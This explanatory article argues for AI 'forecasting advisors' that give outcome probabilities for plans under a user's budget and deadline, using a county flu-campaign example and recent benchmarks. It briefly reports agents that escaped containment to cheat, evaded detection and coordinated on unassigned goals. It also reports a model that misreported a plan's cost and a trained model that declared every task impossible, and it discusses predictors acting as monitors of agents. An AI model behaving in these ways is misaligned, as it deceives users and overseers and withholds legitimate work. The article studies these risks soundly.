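# AI advisors that forecast the outcomes of plans within a user's limits instead of acting

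## What a forecasting advisor is and where the idea came from

A forecasting advisor is a proposed kind of AI system that helps people choose between plans but does not carry them out. The user states a goal and fixed limits, usually a budget and a deadline. For each plan, the system lists the possible results and the probability of each. The user then decides which plan, if any, to carry out. Most commercial AI systems instead recommend one course of action or take it themselves.

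To illustrate the difference, suppose a county health officer has $200,000 and 12 weeks to raise flu vaccination. During the same 12 weeks last year, 40,000 residents got a flu shot. She asks two systems for help.

One is an agent, a system that chooses and takes actions to reach a goal. It chooses weekend clinics, books school gyms, hires nurses through a staffing agency, sends text messages to 90,000 phones and pays the invoices. The officer gets progress reports. If the clinics stay half empty, she finds out after much of the money has been spent.

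The other is an advisor. Her staff is discussing four plans, and the advisor drops one of them, a television campaign, because it would cost $350,000. It then forecasts how many residents would get a shot within the 12 weeks under each of the other three plans, and does nothing else.

| Plan | p10 | p50 | p90 | Chance of at least 46,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend clinics | 42,000 | 46,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
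| Text-message reminders | 43,000 | 44,500 | 46,000 | 10% |
| Mobile van | 40,000 | 45,000 | 54,000 | 44% |

Each row summarizes a probability distribution, which lists every possible result and its probability. The full list would have thousands of entries, so the table gives only three quantiles. These are the values that the result has a 10% (p10), 50% (p50) and 90% (p90) chance of falling below. With the van, the officer has a 10% chance of ending up below last year's 40,000 and a 10% chance of beating 54,000.

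Clinics have the highest p50, so someone who wanted a single answer would probably get that one. But if the county board will cut the program unless the officer clearly beats last year's result, reminders are the safer plan, since even their p10 is 43,000. If a state grant depends on reaching 46,000, reminders have almost no chance of securing it. The van is a gamble that some counties can accept. The right choice depends on what the officer needs the result for, which she is better placed to judge than the system is.

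The numbers are useful only if they can be trusted, and the usual test is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match what happens. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. When it gives many p10 values, about one result in ten falls below them. If the officer sends out the van and only 39,000 people get a shot, the forecast may still have been good, because results that low should occur one time in ten. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts, which is difficult for a county that runs one flu campaign a year.

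### Tool AI and oracle AI

The idea grew out of a 2012 argument about the dangers of AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worried about machines far more intelligent than people. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected such a machine to pursue some goal with great power, so it wanted research on how to give the machine the right goal. Karnofsky objected that it had neglected a different kind of machine, which he called a tool.

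Karnofsky modeled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and get another. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximize some quantity, given a body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool shows the user a summary of the calculation, including the action, the intermediate results it would probably bring, and other actions that also score well. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all the software of his day, programmers could separate the calculation from the second step, and so could choose between executing and summarizing. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud in the game, but it could instead display its top candidates with a score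 beside each.

He had worked out much of this a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is a better guide to forecasting advisors than the famous post because the emails contain two different programs. The first, which is two lines long, takes the data and a hypothetical action and prints a prediction of what would happen. The second turns the user's wishes into a scoring function, predicts and scores the result of every possible action, and reports the highest-scoring one, along with displays of what to expect at different times and under different assumptions.

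The forecasting advisor developed from the two-line program. The scoring program weighs the results against one another for the user, so any misreading of what the user wants affects its answer. An advisor leaves the weighing to the health officer. She has more to read and a harder choice to make, but nobody has to write down her values in advance. Both programs depend on the same prediction component. Karnofsky thought it was the only part that had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and when he asked Tallinn which part worried him, Tallinn picked that one.

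A related idea is oracle AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They examine methods of controlling one, which they consider a hard problem even for such a limited AI. A tool also takes questions and returns answers, but Karnofsky thought the two differed in their motivation. He took "oracle" to mean either a hostile AI confined by its keepers or an AI whose designers have managed to make it want to answer helpfully. A tool in his sense doesn't want anything, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

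The labels were never very firm, and in the emails Karnofsky was content to call his own design a form of oracle. The lasting disagreement is over whether a machine that predicts the world well enough to be useful can lack goals. According to the short entry on tool AI at LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI has similar difficulties with specification and safety.

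### The three parts of the proposal

The advisor outputs a distribution, whereas Karnofsky's scoring program could work with only a ranking and a route planner usually shows one travel time per route. More recent work focuses on probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a statement about the world and a context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. Software around it can withhold an answer that looks dangerous. A series of these true-or-false statements is enough to build a row of the officer's table, with the probability that more than 42,000 residents get a shot, that more than 43,000 do, and so on.

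The user sets the limits and can change them. When Karnofsky described Google Maps to Tallinn, he included the option of adding a constraint after the first answer, such as insisting on a certain road, so that the program works out new directions. The officer's $200,000 and 12 weeks are constraints of this kind, called resource caps, which are upper limits on what a plan may use. Running the same request at $150,000 would give her some idea of what the last $50,000 buys.

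The system does not act, so it doesn't book rooms or spend money. Gathering information can also be a form of action, so Karnofsky had the tool take its data as given, except perhaps for a few simple lookups that its makers had judged safe beforehand. Where more data would help, the tool would explain what to collect and why. For example, if its forecast for the mobile van had a wide range, the advisor might point out that a one-week trial in two neighborhoods would narrow it, and the officer would decide whether to run the trial.

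*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that an agent is dangerous only if it has all three pillars of agency: affordances (the means of affecting the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. An advisor keeps the intelligence. Removing most of the affordances is easy, since the county can decline to connect the system to its bank account. Removing goals is harder, because nobody can confirm their absence by looking at the output.

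### Chatbots, agents and the return of the idea

Today's chatbots and agents both rest on language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. The probabilities they calculate are probabilities of words. How likely people are to write that clinics will draw a crowd is a different quantity from how likely clinics are to draw one. Bengio and colleagues design their system around this distinction. Its data records the fact that somebody made a claim separately from the claim itself, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true.

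After this first stage, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent. Chatbots have often been scored on the approval of human raters, which can teach them to please. If the officer asked a chatbot about the flu campaign, it might well return a few confident paragraphs in favor of weekend clinics. That could be good advice, but it wouldn't tell her that reminders were the safest plan or that the van had a real chance of reaching 54,000. She could ask for probabilities and the chatbot would supply some, but their reliability would depend on how developers had trained it.

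Agents are typically scored on whether they complete the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in tests by the nonprofit METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models remain weaker at tasks that take judgment than at coding. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

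In 2012 Karnofsky argued that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and he thought it unlikely that agents would be easier to build. By 2016 he no longer thought that the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI researchers worried about the dangers, as he wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, also gives a technical reason for doubting the tool approach, which is that reinforcement learning may make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He added that he had been counting on people being able to see how a program reaches its answers, and that modern learning methods make this very hard. He thought the tool approach was more likely than before to prove infeasible, but he did not rule it out. The industry's turn toward agents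 since then fits that guess, but it does not show that tools are impossible, because companies may simply have found agents easier to sell.

The idea came back mostly because of how agents have behaved. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes recent incidents in which agents broke out of their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated toward goals that nobody had given them. Bengio had launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, 2026). The probability-returning system described above comes from LawZero's project, Scientist AI. Its builders also have in mind a use beyond advising people, and *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same predictor as a supervisor for agents: an agent might propose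 to install a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. The forecast would then go to a larger system of controls. The health officer's case is simpler to set up, but it relies on a person to read the forecast well.

Whether she should want such an advisor depends on four things the table doesn't show. The first is whether anyone can train a system to make these forecasts. Developers can check a route planner's estimates against a huge number of finished trips, but the county will carry out one plan and never see how the other two would have gone. The second is whether the limits hold, or whether a plan forecast to fit within $200,000 costs $260,000 by week nine. The third is whether the system stays an advisor. Tallinn thought in 2011 that a short loop of code would be enough to turn a good predictor into something that acts, and training might produce goals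 even if nobody adds the loop. The fourth is whether people decide better with the forecast in front of them. An officer who looks only at the p50 column will choose the clinics, which the chatbot could have recommended anyway.

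## Forecasting what would happen under each plan

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what happens if a stated condition holds. Each row of the health officer's table is a conditional forecast, but the "if" in it can mean two things.

P(Y | A) is the probability of a result Y among people who chose plan A. To estimate it for mobile clinics, an advisor could count how many of the counties that ran them met their vaccination targets. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability of Y if someone deliberately brings about A, regardless of what would otherwise have happened. The officer needs a forecast of P(Y | do(A)), called an interventional forecast, because she is about to make the choice herself.

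The two probabilities can differ when something influences both the choice and the result. Statisticians call this a confounder. In a hypothetical group of 100 counties, half have plenty of nurses and half have too few. Each county ran either mobile clinics or text reminders last year.

| Counties | Met the target with mobile clinics | Met the target with text reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of nurses | 28 of 40 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
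| Short of nurses | 2 of 10 (20%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Reminders did ten points better than mobile clinics both in counties with plenty of nurses and in counties without. If the officer went by the bottom row, she would choose clinics. They look better overall because the counties that chose them were mostly well staffed, and well-staffed counties tend to meet their targets anyway.

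For the interventional forecast, imagine all 100 counties running clinics. At the rates in the table, 35 of the well-staffed counties and 10 of the others would meet the target, so P(Y | do(clinics)) is 45%. If all of them sent reminders, 40 and 15 would, which makes 55%. In symbols, with z for the level of staffing:

P(Y | A) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | A, z) × P(z)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The first weights each staffing level by how common it is among counties that chose the plan, and the second by how common it is among all counties. An officer who knows that her own county is short of nurses can compare 20% with 30% directly. All of this assumes that staffing is the only confounder and that it was recorded. Real counties also differ in wealth, trust in doctors and much else that nobody has recorded.

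Calibration does not prevent this error. An advisor that gave every county that chose clinics a 60% chance of meeting the target would be perfectly calibrated, because 60% of them did meet it, but it would still lead the officer to choose the worse plan.

The same mistake can happen without any data set. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, criticizes a proposal for making decisions with betting markets, in which the bets on each option count only if somebody chooses that option. Suppose traders believe that Tesla would do slightly better if it replaced Elon Musk as chief executive, but they have also heard a rumor that the chair of the board hates him enough to wreck the company. If she fires him, the rumor is probably true, so traders will bet that firing him would lead to a low share price, even though they think the firing itself would help. The confounder is the chair's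 motive, which could lead her both to fire Musk and to harm the company. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had already worked through a similar case, with invented numbers, about an election and a nuclear attack.

The economist Robin Hanson, futarchy's inventor, had warned in 2013 that decision-makers' hidden knowledge could distort such prices. He replied to Dynomight that bettors and decision-makers should use the same conditional, but declined to say which. This doesn't help the officer, though it may be a fair defense of markets. If an advisor treats her interest in mobile clinics as a sign that she has nurses to spare, its forecast will be too high. It should ask about her nurses first, and then treat her choice of plan as no further evidence about her county.

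### The advisor's output

The officer's staff has now merged the weekend clinics and the van into one plan for mobile clinics that move between neighborhoods. The advisor compares this plan with the reminders.

| Plan | Cost | Extra vaccinations, p10 | p50 | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders | $40,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Mobile clinics | About $170,000, with a 15% chance of exceeding $200,000 | 500 | 2,400 | 4,000 |

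"Extra" means the number of people vaccinated under the plan, minus the number who would get a shot this season if the county did nothing. Last year's 40,000 is the wrong baseline because a bad flu season can lead thousands more people to get vaccinated without any campaign. If about 43,500 people would get a shot this year anyway, reminders would raise the total to about 44,500, and the officer could credit them with only about 1,000 vaccinations.

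At the median forecast, an extra vaccination costs $40 with reminders and about $71 with clinics. Clinics probably bring more than twice as many extra vaccinations as reminders, but they have a 10% chance of bringing fewer than 500, which is below even the 10th percentile for reminders. Clinics might also exceed the budget.

An outcome distribution also differs from a planner's scenario, which is a story about how things might go. For example, an ice storm closes the roads in week three, a quarter of the nurses catch flu, and the clinics stand empty for ten days. A scenario becomes part of a forecast once somebody gives it a probability, but planners often write several without probabilities to check a plan for weak points. That is fine as long as nobody reads "best case, base case, worst case" as p90, p50 and p10. The worst case might have a 20% chance or a 0.1% chance, and the officer would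 want to prepare very differently for each.

### Learning from plans that nobody carries out

To learn to fill in this table, a system needs to compare its forecasts with results, but the county will have results for at most one plan. This also makes it hard to reward a forecaster fairly, since its forecasts for rejected plans are never tested.

Randomized trials partly solve the problem. If a state assigned clinics and reminders to 100 counties by lottery, staffing would not influence which plan a county got, and P(Y | A) would equal P(Y | do(A)). But a trial takes a whole season, and most choices are made without one.

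An easier way is to use a simulator, where a researcher can save a simulated world, copy it, change one thing in the copy and run both. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists such paired runs among the methods that help a model distinguish P(Y | A) from P(Y | do(A)). It also warns that two plausible runs can make a bad comparison if they differ in some hidden background condition. Copying the whole saved state ensures that these conditions are the same in both runs at the moment of the change.

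*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models' forecasts in Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. Lee and colleagues stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a report of about 300 lines with tables, histories and maps, and asked about later turns, such as whether a certain civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The main set has 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 worlds. Answers were graded with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The nine models' averages ranged from 0.220, for GPT-5.1, to 0.313, so some did worse than if they had always answered 50%. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in the forecasting.

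For the interventional questions, the researchers copied the saved game and either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model made one forecast before learning of the change and another after, and the researchers graded both against what happened in the changed game. All nine models' second forecasts were better on average, with average gains across models of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

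The researchers tested whether starting a question with "if" is enough to change a model's answers. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a placebo condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165, against 0.169 with no condition, so the wording made almost no difference. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360.

Knowing about a change improved the forecasts, even though the score with a real change was more than twice as bad. The gains come from comparing forecasts of the changed game made with and without knowledge of the change, while the worse score comes from comparing the changed game with the original. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a civilization will have more than 25 cities. In the original game the civilization doesn't get there, and the model scores 0.04. In the changed game it does. A model that stayed at 20% would score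 0.64, while one that was told about the change and moved to 30% would score 0.49. Updating improves the score by 0.15, but the forecast is still far worse than it was for the original game because the model didn't raise its probability nearly enough.

A score of 0.360 is also worse than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. An advisor that handles a change of government this badly would do the user more harm than flipping a coin. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one model and one intervention, and Lee and colleagues present these pilots as demonstrations. Stronger models have come out since. The game's rule-following opponents are also simpler than people. In some of the longest forecasts, about half of the treasury results fell below the stated 10th percentile, when only about 10% should have.

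The researchers also suggest running the same starting position many times with different random numbers and comparing a forecast with how often each result occurs. This would suit an advisor well, because a thousand runs would show what the forecast range should have been, while one run can show only whether a result fell inside it.

### Plans outside past experience

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasters can predict the effects of interventions larger than any they have seen. It uses 100 series of measurements from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with known relationships imposed between each series and up to five inputs. In each of the 37,665 tasks, a model is given a history in which the inputs changed at least once and the measurement responded, and it must forecast the response to one more change. That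 change repeats an earlier one in "Replay" tasks and takes the inputs beyond their past range in "Novel" tasks.

The researchers measured skill as the percentage by which a model reduces the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. The models' skill ranged from 48% to 85% on Replay tasks and from −7% to 50% on Novel tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, the best overall, fell from 84.8% to 50.3%. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to past values, did worse than the naive forecast.

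Changing several inputs at once made the Novel tasks much harder. Claude Opus 4.8 had a skill of 75% when one input changed and 19% when five did. Its skill on Novel tasks rose from 24% with the fewest past events to 58% with the most.

The county could easily be in the Novel situation. If it has never texted more than 20,000 people, a campaign to 90,000 phones is outside its experience, and a plan that also adjusts clinic hours and adds a school program changes several inputs at once. Forecasting a real campaign is probably harder than the benchmark, where each input always pushes the measurement in one direction. A third reminder, for example, might annoy people enough to undo the effect of the first two. Ashok and colleagues asked the language models for only a p50, so the results do not show whether those models would have widened their ranges, as an advisor should, when the inputs went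 beyond the history.

### Tests on real treatments and policies

Researchers can also test forecasts against real trials that have already compared a treatment with an alternative. These tests need to measure how well a system predicts the difference between plans, because it could forecast the county's total number of flu shots very well from last year's total without being able to predict how the results of reminders and clinics would differ. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared language models with simple regressions on data from 59,508 people in 62 countries, covering 11 interventions meant to change views on climate. The language models and regressions predicted people's answers about equally well, but differed more in how well they estimated the interventions' effects.

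In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) separates the two abilities using 9,996 comparisons between a treated group and a comparison group, drawn from 7,207 clinical trials. Each system forecasts the difference between the groups twice, once with the full description of the trial and once with the treatment hidden. If hiding the treatment doesn't change the error, the system was not forecasting the treatment's effect. Koyun's measure, interventional skill, is the fraction by which revealing the treatment reduces the squared error.

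On 878 comparisons from recent trials, Claude Sonnet 5's error was 57% lower than a simple baseline's with the treatment shown and 46% lower with it hidden, which gives an interventional skill of 0.20. For a conventional machine-learning model trained on the registry of trials, the reductions were 21% with the treatment shown and 30% with it hidden, so its interventional skill was −0.12. Both models beat the baseline, so an ordinary accuracy test would have suggested that both could predict the effects of drugs.

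The 0.20 is probably an underestimate, because the rest of a trial's description reveals a lot about the treatment. A smaller model, shown the description with the treatment hidden, correctly guessed the class of drug 45% of the time, against 2% by chance. Sonnet 5 also responded sensibly when Koyun altered the question. Swapping the two groups reversed the sign of its forecast in 86% of cases, and substituting an unrelated drug made its forecasts worse than hiding the drug did. But Sonnet 5's 90% ranges contained only 70% of the results, and it may have read about some of the trials during training.

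The most encouraging evidence comes from economics. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, used studies whose authors had publicly registered their plans before seeing the results. Nearly all were randomized, so their results come close to measuring the effect of do(A). She gave the registered plans to language models without internet access and asked for the size of each effect, with a p10 and a p90. She tested each model only on studies whose results came out after its training data ended, to keep it from remembering the answers.

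For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. For five of the six models, between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results fell between the p10 and the p90, close to the ideal 80%. Vivalt also found that the ranges could change decisions. Picking the top tenth of the effects by their p90, rather than by the average forecast, would change between a fifth and two-fifths of the picks.

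An error of 0.053 standard deviations is large relative to the small effect the officer is looking for. When about half of people get a flu shot, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so the error is about 2.6 points. Across 90,000 phones, that is roughly 2,400 vaccinations, more than twice the 1,000 that the reminders are forecast to add. The comparison is rough, since errors are probably smaller for interventions with small effects. Still, a range as narrow as 600 to 1,400 would need good evidence from earlier reminder campaigns. The registered studies may also be easier to forecast than a county's plan, because their authors described them so carefully and the plan might be only two paragraphs in an email.

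Older models tended to predict effects that were too large. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects but systematically overestimated their size. This error is tolerable for someone who only wants to know which plan is best, but much worse for an officer deciding whether any of the plans is worth $170,000.

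Models also have trouble forecasting policies that backfire. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 published policy evaluations, using five styles of prompt and 8,000 trials in total. Asked whether a policy had increased something, decreased it or made no significant difference, the models were right 69.3% of the time. They were right only 39% of the time on a well-known study in which fines for picking children up late from daycare made more parents late. These averages somewhat understate what models can do, because one of the prompts was deliberately misleading, and GPT-5.2 got 94.3% of the direction questions right. But the studies were famous enough that the models' training data probably included accounts of them, which it wouldn't for a new policy that backfires.

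More records of past interventions can improve the forecasts considerably. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how changes to AI systems would affect their performance, using 2,653 records of real experiments. Across five settings, the average correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking was 0.506 without records and 0.774 when it could read earlier experiments from the same setting. Records from other settings usually helped too, but they could mislead. In a setting that already used a training technique called Muon, a simple method that copies the results of the most similar past experiments predicted that a variant of Muon would improve a model's score by 0.018. The variant worsened the score by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, working without any records, predicted that it would worsen by 0.035. A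 county that already sends two reminders a year could make the same kind of mistake if it relied on results from counties that had never sent one.

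## Limits on money, time and other resources

The mobile clinics would probably cost about $170,000 but have a 15% chance of exceeding the officer's $200,000 cap. Whether they fit the budget depends on how strict she intends the cap to be.

A hard cap means that spending never goes above the limit. The clinic plan can't guarantee this, and almost no plan that involves hiring people could, because few costs are certain. In practice, a hard cap needs a stopping rule. For the clinics, the finance office would pay invoices until the total reached $200,000, and then the clinics would close, whether or not they had finished.

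A chance constraint lets a plan exceed the limit with at most a stated probability, α:

P(cost > $200,000) ≤ α

The clinics pass if the officer sets α at 20% and fail if she sets it at 10%. The size of the overrun makes no difference, so a 15% chance of going $1,000 over counts the same as a 15% chance of going $300,000 over.

A price on overspending takes the size of the overrun into account. Suppose the clinics have a 15% chance of going over budget, and that when they do, the overrun averages $30,000. The expected overrun is then $4,500. If the extra money would come out of a school nursing program, the officer might count each dollar of it as three. That adds $9,000 to the cost of the clinics and raises the cost of an extra vaccination from about $71 to about $75, which she might well accept.

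A limit on average cost is much weaker than any of these. The clinics meet it easily, with an average cost of $170,000 against a budget of $200,000, even though they go over budget about one time in seven. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system trained under such a pooled limit can overspend on tasks with tight budgets and make up for it on tasks with generous ones. An advisor can report the probability and likely size of an overrun and let the officer apply her own rule, so it doesn't have to guess which rule she has in mind.

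The officer's limits apply to nurses, vans and weeks, but the advisor also uses its own resources to search for evidence and calculate. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of limit the external budget and the second the internal budget. The internal budget is mostly tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If the county allowed the advisor only $5 of computing, it might read ten reports on past campaigns instead of a hundred. Its forecast ranges should be wider, but the clinics would cost the same. Much of the research on "budget-aware" AI concerns internal budgets, so its results apply only indirectly to the officer's $200,000.

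### Staying under a cap and stopping at it

Suppose the officer asks what the clinics would achieve "within $200,000". An advisor would give the wrong answer if it averaged the results of only those past or simulated runs of the plan that cost less than $200,000, even though this seems to respect her cap.

In the runs that stayed under $200,000, the staffing agency charged what it had quoted, the nurses turned up, and no storm forced the county to rebook its sites. The officer can stop paying at $200,000 but can't make those things happen, so she needs a forecast that includes the runs in which the money ran out and the clinics closed early.

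The table compares the eight-site clinic plan with a fifteen-site version that the staff also likes. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| | Eight sites | Fifteen sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that costs stay under $200,000 | 85% | 40% |
| Average extra vaccinations when they do | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Average extra vaccinations when the money runs out and the clinics close | 1,000 | 800 |
| Average over all runs, with spending stopped at the cap | 2,275 | 2,080 |

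An advisor that kept only the under-budget runs would forecast 2,500 for eight sites and 4,000 for fifteen, so the officer would choose fifteen, even though eight sites do better when the cap is enforced. The error is much larger for a plan that usually exceeds the budget than for one that usually fits it, so this method favors the plans most likely to run out of money.

In symbols, with C for the final cost and B for the cap, the mistaken forecast is

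P(Y | do(A), C ≤ B)

and the officer needs

P(Y | do(A with spending stopped at B)).

Both contain the "do", so an advisor can avoid confounding between counties and still make this mistake. The final cost is a result of the plan, and nobody knows it when the officer chooses.

A fixed discount would not correct the error, because the error can also go the other way. Suppose the clinics go over budget mainly when large crowds come and the county has to buy more vaccine. The runs that stay under budget are then mostly the ones where few people came, and keeping only those makes the plan look worse than it is.

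### Models that produce actions for a requested result

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a reinforcement learning model on records of video games and simulated robots. Each step of a record contained the situation, the action taken, and the total reward still to come in that record. The model learned to predict the action from the situation and the reward still to come. A person enters a high reward as the target, and the model produces the actions that tended to appear in records with that reward. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned in that step from the target.

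The method did about as well as the best existing ones, or better, on several standard tests. In a small demonstration, a model trained only on random walks through a network could produce the shortest route.

Chance plays little part in most of those tests. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed what happens when it matters, using a game with three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The training records contain each action equally often. Among the records that paid 1, two-thirds took the sure payment and one-third took that gamble. A model asked for a reward of 1 copies those proportions, and its average is

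(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

when it could have had 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the gamble really does appear in a third of the records that paid 1.

Paster and colleagues also proved that a model trained this way can consistently deliver a requested result only if knowing that a record ended in that result reveals nothing about how chance events turned out along the way. Their remedy, ESPER, groups records by what the agent did, while a second model checks that the groups reveal nothing about chance events. It then labels each record with its group's average reward and trains on those labels. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.8 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) introduced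 another method that also requests only what the actions control.

A recent result is more favorable to the original approach. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exactly imitating the actions in successful records never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. In one example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the records contain both equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

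This is compatible with the gambling game. If success means receiving 1, imitation raises its frequency from 50% to 83%, but the average is still negative because the remaining cases lose so much. Russo warns about this problem when success means passing a threshold, since the threshold may not match what the user wants. Even when imitation improves the choice, it doesn't make the forecast accurate because, as he explains, a system can copy the actions in successful records but not their luck. If the officer asked which plans had produced 4,000 extra vaccinations elsewhere, she could get a reasonable list of plans but a very inaccurate idea of what they would do for her.

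Later models also accept a spending limit. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one that adapts to different limits without retraining, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty on cost while preserving that flexibility. An advisor needs the same flexibility to forecast a plan's outcomes under a cap of either $150,000 or $200,000. But it must be trained on caps that were set before each project began, because a project's final cost, like its results, depends partly on luck.

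### Teaching an advisor about caps

Real projects are one source of training data. Each record would need the budget the county approved at the start, the final cost and the result. The data would also have to include projects that ran out of money and stopped, which counties have less reason to write up. Budget size is confounded with management quality, since a well-run health department may find it easier to get a large budget.

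Simulated projects avoid this, because a researcher can run the clinics from the same saved starting point with caps of $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000, and stop spending in each run when it reaches the cap. The researcher can also include tasks known to be impossible. *TREK* (2026), a set of travel-planning tasks, does this by calculating costs before setting the budget. Tight budgets are 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan, and loose ones are 35% to 80% above it. Impossible budgets are 55% to 92% of a lower bound on the cost of any plan.

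If the advisor also drafts plans, its developers can penalize drafts that overspend. Lamb and colleagues compared several rules for doing this. They trained small language models to complete tasks in simulated phone apps and a grid game, under budgets for steps, tool calls or tokens. Each model saw its total and remaining budget at every turn. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each rule's rate of success within budget fell below that of the best rule at the same budget.

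| Training rule | Treatment of a run that overspends | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | The run ends at the cap | 7.56 |
| Zero reward | The run continues but earns nothing | 3.33 |
| Fixed penalty | The run earns −1, which is worse than failing within budget | 6.00 |
| Learned price | The penalty grows with how often and how far runs overspend | 2.92 |

The fixed penalty generally kept models within budget most often, but it also prevented some successes, perhaps because it made the models more cautious near the limit. The cut-off, which removes everything after the cap from the training data, did worst of the four. This suggests that an advisor should also learn from full records of projects that overran, even when its user has a hard cap.

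Training should penalize an advisor for overspending only when it drafts plans. If it also lost reward whenever it forecast an overrun, it would learn to forecast fewer of them, and the officer's 15% might become 3% even though the clinics would cost the same.

Rewards for meeting constraints can also backfire when a model drafts plans. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on travel planning with a reward that checked the easy constraints before the hard ones. The model learned to satisfy a few easy constraints and gave the same answer to every request. The researchers then changed the reward so that credit for each hard constraint depended only on the corresponding easy one.

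Sometimes no plan fits within the user's limits. With only $30,000, the officer could afford neither the $40,000 reminders nor the clinics. The advisor should say so plainly and give the cheapest plan's cost and the limit it exceeds. It could also forecast a smaller version, such as texting only the residents who skipped last year's shot, as long as it labels this as a different plan.

A language model can exceed a budget and misreport the total. In *BANGLAPLAN* (2026), a set of planning problems in Bangla, one model answered an impossible problem with a plan that cost one taka more than the budget of 61,799, and reported the total as 60,300. The one-taka overrun is harmless, but a user who trusted the reported total would think they had about 1,500 taka to spare. Ordinary software can add up a plan's costs without making this mistake, so there is little reason to leave the sum to a language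 model.

Training can also make a model too pessimistic. Lin and colleagues let models declare a task impossible instead of estimating the resources needed to finish it. When they trained a small model by reward alone, without first showing it examples of good answers, it either called every task impossible or produced answers in an invalid format.

### How well language models keep to a budget

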